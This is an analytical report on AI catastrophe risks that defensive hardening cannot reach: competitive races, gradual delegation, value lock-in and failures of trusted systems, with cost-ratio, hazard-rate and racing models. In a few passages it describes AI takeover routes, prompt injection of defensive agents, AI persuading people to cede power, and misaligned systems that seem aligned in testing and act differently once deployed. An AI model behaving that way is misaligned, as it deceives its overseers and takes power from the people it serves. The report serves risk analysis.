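# Catastrophic AI risks that defensive hardening does not address

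## What defensive hardening does

Defensive hardening means making targets harder to harm without controlling who has the means to harm them. Examples include air filters in public buildings, networks that detect new pathogens early, software with a mathematical proof that certain flaws are absent, and power supplies that keep running when a part fails. Hardening matters in debates about artificial intelligence because capable AI could give many more people the skills to engineer a virus or break into a computer network. AI systems could also act on goals that their developers and users did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. A government can respond by restricting who has such AI, while hardening aims to make attacks fail regardless of who has it.

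In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who created the Ethereum blockchain, describes what success might look like in a city in 2042 where a pandemic seems to be starting. Wastewater monitoring and public analysis of social media caught the previous two candidates early, but this time prediction markets, where people bet on events, show a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases. Laboratories sequenced the virus yesterday. Pocket air testers already have a software update to detect it from a single breath or from fifteen minutes of exposure to the air in a room, and within weeks any modern medical facility should be able to make a vaccine from open instructions. Most people rely on filtered air and do nothing else yet. Two months later the outbreak is over. About 60% of people wore a mask when the tester beeped and stayed home when they tested positive. Together with the filters, this pushed the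 transmission rate (the number of people each case infects) below one, so that 10,000 cases led to, say, 8,000, and those to 6,400. Twenty years earlier, the same disease might have been five times worse than Covid.

The story is fiction and sympathetic to defensive hardening, but it illustrates how hardening can work. Filters work the same way whether a virus comes from a natural mutation, a laboratory leak or an attack, so nobody in the story has to find out who released it, or whether anybody did. Nobody has to order a lockdown either.

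### Defense dominance as a ratio of costs

Defense dominance is a state in which stopping an attack costs much less than mounting one, so attacks are rarely worthwhile. The idea comes from the study of war. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. In an example from the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, the balance is 3:1 if a state must invest $3 million to succeed against a neighbor that invests $1 million in defense.

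Suppose the prize is worth $2 million to both sides. At a ratio of 3:1, where each dollar spent on defense adds three dollars to the cost of an attack, the defender needs to spend only about $670,000 to make the attack cost more than it could bring in. At 1:3, the defender has to spend more than $6 million, three times what the prize is worth, and so gives up or looks for another kind of protection.

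The ratio can change as spending grows, which matters for anyone who hopes to harden the world step by step. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale*, point out that Lynn-Jones's definition tacitly assumes that if a $3 million attack just beats a $1 million defense, then a $6 million attack just beats a $2 million defense. They replace the single ratio with a function of the defender's investment. If F(A, D) is the success an attacker can expect when it invests A and the defender invests D, their measure is D divided by the smallest A that brings a chosen level of success. This value can change with D, and a larger value means an easier attack, so Lynn-Jones's 3:1 becomes one third.

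A wall along half a border gives little protection because an attacker can mass its forces at the gap, so a complete wall gives much more than twice as much. Garfinkel and Dafoe find a similar pattern in a model of cyberattacks that use previously unknown flaws, where more investment by both sides favors offense at first and defense later. When both sides search for flaws only a little, more searching mostly helps the attacker, who keeps finding flaws the defender missed. When both search very hard, the defender has already found most of what the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe's models are deliberately simple, and they doubt that the pattern holds for missile defense.

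So it could be bad to stop hardening partway. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) reaches a related result in a model of two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. A strong defensive advantage is best for both states, because few arms are enough to keep the peace. A strong offensive advantage is worse, because war is likely, though the wars tend to be short and use few resources. The worst case is in between, where states must arm heavily to deter each other. If that carries over to AI, moving away from extreme offensive advantage could make things worse before it makes them better.

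Present conditions are far from 3:1. According to one study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), biology currently favors offense, and AI may tilt it further. Tools that find software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. In software maintenance, attackers can hide new vulnerabilities inside patches that look helpful. Research cited in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports that this attack costs about a thousandth as much as defending against it, and that automated defenses catch around 62% of attempts. These figures are second-hand and cover only one kind of attack, so they don't describe computer security as a whole. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre is more hopeful. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) summarizes its position as being that AI can be a net benefit to security if defenders adopt it at least as quickly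 as attackers do. Poorly funded organizations with old systems may not manage that, but they still face attackers strengthened by AI.

### Buterin's program

Buterin calls his program d/acc, short for defensive acceleration, though he also uses the "d" for decentralized, democratic and differential. He set it out in a late 2023 essay responding to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Andreessen wanted technology to advance faster. Buterin largely agreed, but he wanted people to choose which technologies to accelerate, and he urged more caution about AI.

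The program covers biological, physical, cyber and information defense. Biological defense includes clean indoor air and open-source vaccines. Physical defense includes solar power and batteries, because a town with its own electricity is hard to cut off. Cyber defense includes secure hardware, programs confined so that a break-in cannot spread, and proofs that code does what it should. Information defense covers cases where people cannot easily agree on who the attacker is, as with misleading claims. Its tools include prediction markets and Community Notes, a feature that lets users of a social network attach corrections to posts. Buterin connects these domains to AI by considering how an AI might take over the world. He argues that cyber defense would counter an AI that hacks computers, biological defense would counter one that makes a plague, and information defense would counter one that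 persuades people to trust it or to distrust each other. He also discusses legal liability for damage and a worldwide capability to pause computing, but he regards both as stopgaps.

Buterin argues for defenses that need no ruler by considering what happens when each element of his program is removed. Without the preference for defense, decentralized technology leaves a world in which catastrophe is always possible, or in which someone poses as the protector and then stays in power permanently. Without decentralization, the central authority can become the source of the danger. He gives the example of Covid, which he says may have started with research funded by major governments (this is unproven), and which the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge as airborne. He sees a similar gap in safety regulation, because governments tend to exempt their own militaries, which he thinks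 are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Without acceleration, societies give up large benefits, and whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead.

Buterin also claims that free societies do best where defense is easy. Where it is hard, he expects a war of all against all that ends in rule by the strongest. His models are Switzerland and Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia where communities long lived largely outside the reach of states. These cases are suggestive but don't test the claim, and feudal Europe complicates it. Buterin says he does not want its lords and castles, yet castles were excellent defenses that few people owned. Easy defense probably helps freedom when ordinary people control the defenses, but may strengthen a lord who controls them. By 2026 Buterin was speaking of "sanctuary technology", which *Vitalik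 Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses as systems that provide safety and coordination without removing individual freedom.

*Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) is favorable to Buterin's 2023 essay but finds gaps in it. It observes that safety is partly a public good, so markets supply too little of it. The makers of Covid vaccines, for example, captured almost none of the value they created. Buterin later proposed new mechanisms for funding such goods, which are still experiments. Nielsen also questions Buterin's polls of his followers, in which the majority preferred waiting ten years for advanced AI to having a single group control it, nine times out of nine. Nielsen notes that people who follow the founder of a decentralized currency are hardly a random sample. His main worry is "recipes for ruin", technologies that could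 destroy civilization and that almost anybody could make once they knew how. If any exist, he thinks d/acc is a good start but does not address the central problem, because the only sensible protection is for nobody to learn the recipe.

### What remains if the defenses work

Other critics doubt that the defenders can win at all. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs*, Byrnes (2022) argues that good artificial general intelligences (AGIs), roughly systems as capable as people across most kinds of work, would in many scenarios fail to protect the world from bad ones that had escaped control. His reasons are that offense often has the advantage, people would hesitate to trust even a friendly AGI with the powers the job requires, and resources are limited. He thinks better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would probably not close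 the gap, which leaves drastic measures such as forcibly preventing anybody from building an AGI. The dispute depends on whether defenders can use their head start and larger resources before an attacker finds the one opening it needs, which nobody has settled. If Byrnes is right, something beyond hardening is clearly needed. The harder question is whether it would still be needed if he is wrong and defenses stop the viruses, the intrusions and the attempts to hold power grids hostage.

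The claim examined here is that defensive hardening would not be enough to prevent an AI catastrophe. Hardening stops deliberate attacks, but it does not address competitive races, gradual delegation to AI systems, value lock-in or accidents from trusted systems.

All of these could happen in the 2042 city without a successful attack. Two companies there might each develop AI faster than they think is safe because the other could get ahead, which is a competitive race. Residents and officials might hand work and decisions to AI systems step by step, each step a free and sensible choice, until people had little influence left over the economy or the state. This handover is called gradual delegation, and the lasting loss of influence that may follow is called gradual disempowerment. A ruling group that no rival could dislodge might fix its own values so firmly that later generations could not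 change them, which is called value lock-in. The AI that runs the air filters is a trusted system, meaning that the operators gave it access because they rely on it. If it fails or turns out to be misaligned, the filters can't protect people from it. AI used for defense has the same problem. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* points out that agents guarding networks are open to prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in the material an agent reads and the agent follows them.

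The cost ratio does not apply here because there is no attacker to deter. The racing companies, the delegating residents and the operators of the filters are not trying to break in anywhere. Hardening may still help a little with some of these dangers, to varying degrees. For example, a state that does not fear attack has one less reason to hurry.

### Risk that accumulates

A danger that survives the hardening can be small in any one year and still be serious. The standard tool here is the hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. Call it h, and suppose it is constant. Over a short stretch of time Δt, the world comes through safely with probability 1 − hΔt. Coming through a long period t means coming through every short stretch in it, so the probabilities multiply, and as the stretches get shorter the product approaches e^(−ht).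 The chance of at least one disaster by time t is therefore

1 − e^(−ht).

Suppose, for illustration, that the annual hazard of catastrophe is 1.5% from attacks and 0.5% from all other causes. If the two are independent, the rates add to 2% a year.

| Illustrative case | Hazard per year | Chance of disaster in 50 years | Chance in 200 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No hardening | 2% | 63% | 98% |
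| Hardening stops nine attacks in ten | 0.65% | 28% | 73% |
| Hardening stops every attack | 0.5% | 22% | 63% |

In this example, hardening cuts the fifty-year risk by more than half. But going from very good defenses to perfect ones lowers that risk by only about six more percentage points, and even perfect defenses leave a 63% risk over two centuries. After a certain point, the gains come from reducing the 0.5% annual risk that hardening does not address.

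This assumes that h stays constant. If h falls over time, the total risk can stay below a fixed limit. For example, a hazard that starts at 1% a year and halves smoothly every twenty years never adds up to more than about a 25% chance, however long one waits. The total risk therefore depends heavily on whether the remaining dangers fade as people learn to manage them or last as long as AI does. The formula also suits accidents, which happen on a particular day, better than gradual delegation, which has no such day. The closest equivalent is the point after which people could no longer take back what they had handed over, and they might well fail to notice it.

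A minister in a well-defended country, where the filters work and the software is sound, might ask an adviser whether anything else needs doing. The adviser would first sort the risks by whether a defense can reach them at all. The next step would be to check whether developers are racing, how far people have delegated to AI, whether anybody could make their values permanent, and what could go wrong inside the systems that everybody trusts. The adviser would then ask how much power is needed to handle the remaining risks. Separate actors may be able to handle them in an undirected world, where no body has the power or mandate to steer AI development as a whole. Or the job may need a coordinating actor, which could be anything from a treaty organization to a world government, so long as it can bind several powerful parties to a common rule. Buterin's warning about centralized power is a good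 reason to leave that question until last, since an adviser who begins with the coordinating actor will easily find risks to justify it.

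## How to tell which risks a defense can reach

An adviser can start sorting the risks by asking whether each one involves an attacker, whether the harm comes from outside, and whether the people harmed would refuse it if asked beforehand. Filters, patches and vaccines are useful when all three answers are yes, and each no reduces what a defense can do.

The questions are a rule of thumb, and there is a reason behind each one. A defender can make an attack take more money or effort than the attacker has, but a badly tested product can cause harm without an attacker. Harm from outside has to cross a boundary, such as the lining of the lungs, a login page or a national border, and a defender can put a barrier there. Refusal matters because a barrier only helps if the people behind it want to keep it closed. For example, nobody in Buterin's 2042 city wants the virus, but most residents might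 want an AI that runs the hospital well.

Of the three, the presence of an attacker probably matters least. Deterrence requires an attacker, but a barrier doesn't. An air filter still catches a virus that escapes from a laboratory by accident. A barrier doesn't help when the harm starts inside it or when people choose to let the harm in.

### Misuse, accident and structure

Writers on AI risk have often divided it into misuse, where somebody uses AI to do harm, and accident, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the system or the system that went wrong. They add a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions and how that situation shapes the technology.

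One of their illustrations is the outbreak of the First World War. On a prominent interpretation, interlocking railway schedules forced European governments to decide quickly between mobilizing fully and not mobilizing at all, which helped start and widen the war. Historians still dispute this, but if it is right, the railways contributed to a catastrophe even though nobody misused them and the trains ran as planned.

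You can tell misuse and accident risks from structural ones by asking how much the risk would fall if one person behaved better. If a terrorist loses access to the technology, or an engineer takes more care, misuse or an accident becomes much less likely. A structural risk stays about the same, because anyone else in that position would face the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

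An adviser can make the same mistake by applying the three questions only to the last step. Suppose AI became so good at tracking missile submarines that a state no longer trusted its ability to strike back after an attack. In a crisis, that state might launch first out of fear. The answer to all three questions is yes for the launch itself, so the adviser might recommend missile defense and overlook the fear that led to the launch. Asking the questions about every step that led to the harm avoids this mistake.

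Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car shows how much the diagnosis of an accident can change the advice that follows. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Anyone who treated the crash as a technical accident would have recommended better sensors, even though the sensors had worked.

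In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) avoids the standard security term "threat modeling" because it implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear one. Chin describes each risk along seven dimensions, including whether anybody intends the harm and whether one agent or the interaction of several produces it. Chin classifies chemical and biological attacks as intentional, with a single agent and a direct path from capability to harm. Defensive hardening is best suited to risks with this profile.

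### Four ways for a world to be vulnerable

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), but the urn may also hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states have limited power to prevent crimes, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them.

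Bostrom counts an event as devastating if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He describes four kinds of vulnerability, and barriers work much better against some than others.

In "easy nukes" (Type 1), anybody can build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Very few people want to destroy a city, but among the millions who could, some would. By Bostrom's criteria, defense alone could in principle remove this vulnerability if it affordably kept the explosions from doing unacceptable damage, but he suspects that no such protection against nuclear weapons is possible. He also favors speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, which anticipates part of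 Buterin's program, but does not expect this to be enough where protection stays much harder than destruction.

Where no protection exists, his remedy is very intrusive preventive policing. He imagines everybody wearing a neck device whose cameras and microphones feed AI software that alerts officers to suspicious activity. At about $140 per person per year, he calculates, this would cost less than 1% of world GDP. The threat of punishment would not be enough, because some people do not care whether they get caught. A working filter is especially valuable because it stops these people without requiring anyone to wear a camera.

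"Safe first strike" (Type 2a) concerns a few powerful actors, usually states, that gain from using a devastating weapon before a rival does. Hardening can help by removing the fear that motivates the attack. Nuclear submarines and mobile launchers made the Cold War more stable because each side could expect to retaliate. Hardened missile silos had a less certain effect, because enough of them could protect one side's ability to strike back, but an arsenal that large would also threaten the other side with a first strike. Bostrom's remedy is global governance, such as a ban with inspections. He warns that more domestic surveillance might well make conflict between states worse.

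In "worse global warming" (Type 2b), no single actor can do much damage, but a great many actors each have a reason to do a little. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction X of annual income, and devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He thinks an X below 1% might be enough to tempt half of humanity. If people became altruistic enough that it took 2%, this would prevent disaster only when the gain was between 1% and 2%. There is no attacker, and the people doing the damage are among its victims. The remedy is for states to regulate the activity and for some global institution to make free-riding states do the same. Policing does not have to catch everybody, since this kind of damage builds up slowly.

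A technology can carry a hidden danger, as in "surprising strangelets" (Type 0), where a physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet. Bostrom's real example of a hidden flaw is the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. Scientists expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in the bomb would not add to the yield. More caution might help against such dangers, but only until somebody less cautious obtains the technology.

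Bostrom counts a disaster as this last kind only if the people involved would have gone ahead even if they had been well coordinated. Suppose the Manhattan Project had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to be sure. Its leaders would presumably have preferred to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get a bomb first. Bostrom classifies that case as a problem of powerful actors' incentives, although nobody in it wants to do harm.

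### Four cases

The table applies the questions to four cases that an adviser might face. The last two columns show the nearest match in each classification, though no match is perfect.

| Case | Attacker? | From outside? | Would the victims refuse? | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Bostrom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A terrorist releases a pathogen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Misuse | Type 1 |
| A company releases an undertested model | No | For bystanders, but customers install it | Probably, if they knew | Accident with structural causes | Type 2a or Type 0 |
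| An agency hands its decisions to AI | No | No | Mostly not | Structure | Type 2b |
| A model that many organizations share fails everywhere | No | No | They would refuse the failure, but they chose the model | Accident, perhaps with structural causes | Type 0 if nobody saw the flaw |

The undertested model is harder to classify than the pathogen. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, an online essay, one commenter placed negligent but unintended disasters between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that "accident" does not rule out blame, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. For the adviser, the label matters less than why the company released the model. If it would have waited had its rivals waited too, the problem is a race. If it would have released the model anyway, it needs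 better testing or a stricter regulator. Hardening can prevent some of the harm, for instance by fixing the software flaws that criminals would use the model to find, but it does not protect a customer who relies on the model and gets bad advice.

A barrier helps least when an agency gives up control willingly. A benefits office might let an AI system draft decisions, then approve the simple ones, and eventually approve nearly all of them. If the system is faster and makes fewer mistakes, staff and claimants may welcome each step. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone is not a loss of control, because people may keep the right to decide, the means to replace the system and institutions that can change the arrangement. The danger is that people lose these safeguards, which is a central concern of research on gradual disempowerment.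 For example, by the time the office wants to take decisions back, its staff may no longer know how to make them.

In the last case, hospitals, banks and power companies have all bought the same model, and an unusual input makes it fail in all of them on the same day. This is called a correlated failure. Isolating the bank's systems from the hospital's would not help, because both already have the flaw. But a hospital whose staff can still work without the model would cope much better, and many people would call that a defense.

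### A wider meaning of defense

The main reply is that defense can mean much more than barriers. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. In its model, developers build a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it in a way that could do harm, a first harm follows, and then a wider impact. Adaptation works on the last three steps. Avoidance makes the potentially harmful use harder or more costly, defense keeps that use from causing the first harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

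A company can respond in three ways to the threat of an email written to trick a particular employee into giving away a password. For avoidance, it can make staff contact details hard to find. For defense, it can train its staff and require a colleague's approval before anybody opens sensitive files. For remedy, it can keep false documents on its servers, so that a thief who gets in gets less useful information.

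Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to the loss of control to AI decision-makers, a case with no attacker. They expect that simple cost-benefit analysis could lead institutions to rely on AI, and that people might then need AI auditors to check work too complex for them to supervise. To avoid this, governments could restrict automation in some high-stakes roles until the systems have proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials for new drugs. Defenses could include mandatory human oversight, audits of important decisions before anyone acts on them, and attempts to fool the auditors to find their weak points. As a remedy, agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, the way antitrust authorities act against companies. Bernardi and colleagues offer these examples to prompt ideas and do not claim they would work.

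The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) similarly defines resilience broadly, as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Its examples include human-in-the-loop design, which keeps a person in the process so that critical functions continue when an AI system fails because of an attack, an error or unexpected behavior. The report also lists unemployment insurance and retraining as possible responses to job losses.

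The correction is fair. In the wider sense, defense does reach the delegating agency and the shared model, and a resilient society has some protection against accidents in systems it trusts. But defense in this wider sense also has limits.

By definition, adaptation takes as given which capabilities developers create and how these spread. So it does not slow a race between developers, though it may reduce the resulting harm. Bernardi and colleagues compare it to adjusting to a warmer climate rather than cutting emissions, and present it as a complement to controls on AI capabilities, not a replacement.

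Many of the wider measures are also rules that somebody has to impose. An air filter protects a building even if the neighbors have none. Requiring human approval of every important decision slows an organization down, and a company or an army will feel pressure to drop the requirement if its rivals have. Bernardi and colleagues recognize this, listing international coordination and institutions that can solve collective action problems among the things adaptation may need. A ministry can order human oversight in its own offices but not in a foreign army, so calling oversight "resilience" leaves open who could enforce it on everybody.

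A remedy depends on someone still being able to act after the harm occurs. Removing a harmful AI decision-maker, for example, takes an authority that does not depend on the system. Bernardi and colleagues worry about harms that become permanent if nobody curbs them in time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines an existential catastrophe as one from which humanity could never recover its full potential. Such a catastrophe, of which value lock-in would be a clear example, rules out learning from the mistake.

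Bengio and colleagues also find few concrete results on how well most resilience measures for AI work. The tools for measuring resilience are narrower than its definitions. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of a country's vulnerability, its ability to cope with a shock and its ability to adapt over time. So far the indicators cover only cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks, though Gandhi and colleagues say future versions should cover more. When they tried the framework on Australia, they could identify gaps but found it difficult to judge whether the country was resilient enough, because there was no agreed baseline. A government could use these indicators to learn something about its readiness for attacks, but very little about what its own agencies have delegated to AI.

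### How much sorting matters

The earlier example assumed, for illustration, a hazard of 1.5% a year from attacks and 0.5% from all other causes. It shows why risks are worth sorting carefully. Stopping nine in ten attacks cut the fifty-year risk from 63% to 28%. Cutting the remaining hazard from attacks by another 90% leaves a total of 0.015 + 0.5 = 0.515% a year, which lowers the fifty-year risk only to 23%.

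The first round of hardening lowers the fifty-year risk by about 35 percentage points, and the second, which might well cost more, lowers it by about 5. After the first round, other causes make up roughly three quarters of the remaining hazard, up from one quarter at the start. Halving the hazard from those causes at that point would lower the risk to 18%, a reduction about twice as large as that from the second round of hardening.

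The numbers are invented, and real ones could change the order of priorities. If other causes added only 0.05 points a year, the second round would be worth more than halving them. The example also assumes that stopping nine attacks in ten removes nine tenths of the hazard. That is true if attacks are separate and rare, but not if most of the hazard comes from the chance that a new weapon suddenly becomes available to thousands of people, because the tenth who get through might still be enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom similarly estimates that halving the number of people willing to use such a weapon might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, since nobody knows whether devastation would take hundreds of them or just one.

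The two parts of the hazard are also not really independent. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that blocking one path to catastrophe lowers the risk from that path, but that claims about overall risk must also account for other paths and shared weaknesses. The second round of hardening takes 0.135 points off the annual hazard. If it does so by giving AI systems wider access to networks and laboratories, and that access adds more than 0.135 points to the hazard from accidents, the country ends up less safe than before.

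### Where the sorting goes wrong

AI risks often fit several categories at once. Grey and Segerie divide them into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, but they stress that these overlap and cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks in which many did not fit any single category. The online post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* similarly notes that structural risk overlaps with both misuse and accident.

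The question about refusal can give the wrong answer in cases of persuasion. A person an AI has talked into handing over power will say, if asked, that they are happy with the arrangement. The question only works if the adviser imagines asking them beforehand and giving them all the facts.

A misaligned AI is the most serious case, because defenses that stop it in one setting may not stop the same AI in another. Suppose such a system runs on a stranger's server and tries to break into a water company. It is an outside attacker that the company would refuse to let in, and good security may well keep it out. Now suppose the company buys the system, tests it, finds nothing wrong and lets it run the pumps. Grey and Segerie describe systems that appear aligned during training and reveal different priorities once deployed with enough capability. The system has the same goals as before, but it no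 longer has to break in, and the staff would say they want it there. In one sense it is still an attacker, but it now has the access that the defenses were meant to deny it.

An adviser who classifies misaligned AI once, as an attack, will therefore overestimate what hardening can do. Suppose a third of the 1.5 points in the example comes from systems that somebody will have given access by the time they do harm. Hardening can then reduce only one point of the hazard. Cutting that point by 90% leaves a total hazard of 1.1% a year, which makes the fifty-year risk 42% rather than 28%. To avoid this mistake, the adviser has to classify each system by the access it would have when it does harm, and reclassify it whenever somebody gives it more access.

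## Why defended companies may still race

Air filters and secure software cannot stop the race between the two AI companies in Buterin's 2042 city, but they can change it. A company that expects the city's defenses to prevent most disasters has less to fear from going fast. Economists and AI researchers have built simple mathematical models of such races. These models can help an adviser work out when hardening would slow a race and when it might speed one up.

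### Racing without an attacker

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early formal model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

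A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward rivals. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is random, between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability matters more for winning than cutting corners does.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. On the other hand, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

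s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. At this point no team can do better by changing its own safety alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

With five teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%, even though nobody attacks anyone or wants a disaster. If all five chose complete safety, each would still win one time in five, but its AI would always work, so its expected payoff would rise from 0.08 to 0.2. However, a team that took full precautions alone would cut its chance of winning from 20% to about 3%.

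Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2 and e = 1, the chances of disaster are:

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that learns it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and when every team can see the ranking, the leader cuts safety if the runner-up is close behind. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. At µ = 6 and e = 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about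 2% to 0.5%.

The teams choose their level of safety once and cannot react to each other afterwards. Real companies can react to each other, which could either speed up a race or help restrain it.

### Two companies and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can observe each other and change speed at any time. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold represents how much capability the world can handle. It rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1, for instance because alignment research progresses or institutions prepare.

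A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. The hazard rate may rise as the firm moves further above it. Pausing does not end the danger immediately, because a model that is already too capable stays dangerous until safety catches up.

A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. The firms discount future profits at rate r. Suppose, for illustration, that α = 0.6, β = 0.3, g = 0.5 and r = 0.5, with time in years. If one firm moves at full speed for a year while its rival stands still, its profits rise by 82% and its rival's fall by 26%. If both race, each firm's profits grow by 35% a year. If both move at half speed, in step with the threshold, they grow by 16% a year.

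Fudenberg and Koh call moving in step with the threshold pacing. To compare pacing with racing, start both firms on the threshold with a profit of 1 a year, and suppose that the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. Profits that grow at rate γ and face a hazard λ are worth 1/(r + λ − γ) in total. If both firms pace, there is no hazard and profits grow at g(α − β) = 0.15, so each firm gets 1/0.35, or about 2.86. If both race, profits grow at α − β = 0.3, so each gets 1/(0.2 + λ). Pacing is at least as good when

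λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.15.

The right-hand side is the profit growth that both firms give up by slowing down together. They are willing to slow down only if the hazard they avoid is at least as large as that growth. The discount rate cancels out, so it affects how much each option is worth but not which one is better.

Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem uses this cutoff and a higher one, (1 − g)α, which is 0.30 here. It gives three regions:

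| Hazard above the threshold | What can last |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.15 a year | Racing, but not permanent joint pacing |
| From 0.15 to 0.30 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 0.30 | Pacing, but not unconditional racing by both firms |

Below 0.15, no promise to pace forever can hold. A firm that races forever gets at least as much as it would if both raced, whatever its rival does, because the rival can never get further ahead than it would by racing too. If firms get more when both race than when both pace, either one would break the promise.

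From 0.15 to 0.30, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this, using different parameters, with a leader that starts on the threshold and a rival a little way behind. If the rival will also pace once it catches up, the leader's slowdown leads to lasting safety. If the rival will race regardless, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit by slowing down until the rival catches up, compared with 0.3448 by racing from the start. The difference is about 1.5%, but a profit-maximizing leader would still race.

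The higher cutoff uses α alone because a leader that slows down by itself gives up growth while its rival keeps going. When both slow down, each firm gains from the other's slowdown. Above 0.30, the danger is great enough that the leader benefits from slowing briefly even if its rival never does.

These cutoffs apply to firms that start on the threshold, and firms already past it are harder to hold back. At a hazard of 0.20, two tied firms past the threshold would rather pause together than race only if safety could catch up within about five months. If it took longer, they would lose too much growth while still facing the hazard.

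### Two ways for hardening to change the race

Fudenberg and Koh do not discuss air filters or secure software, so applying their cutoffs to defensive hardening is this report's inference. The answer depends on which number the hardening changes.

Defensive hardening might lower the hazard. With good filters and sound software, an AI that is too capable for the current state of safety has fewer ways to cause a catastrophe. Or hardening might raise g, the rate at which the threshold advances. A defense program that kept finding and closing weaknesses as AI improved would let the world handle more capable systems each year, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's description of institutional preparedness.

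| Illustrative case | Hazard | g | Value of pacing | Value of racing | What can last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No hardening | 0.20 | 0.5 | 2.86 | 2.50 | Either |
| Hardening lowers the hazard | 0.10 | 0.5 | 2.86 | 3.33 | Racing only |
| Hardening lowers the hazard and raises g | 0.10 | 0.75 | 3.64 | 3.33 | Either |
| Hardening only raises g | 0.20 | 0.75 | 3.64 | 2.50 | Pacing only |

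Cutting the hazard from 0.20 to 0.10 makes the world half as dangerous when capability runs ahead of safety, but it also removes the firms' reason to pace, because 0.10 is below the cutoff of 0.15. If both race from the threshold at a hazard of 0.10, the chance of a disaster within ten years is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, compared with zero if they pace.

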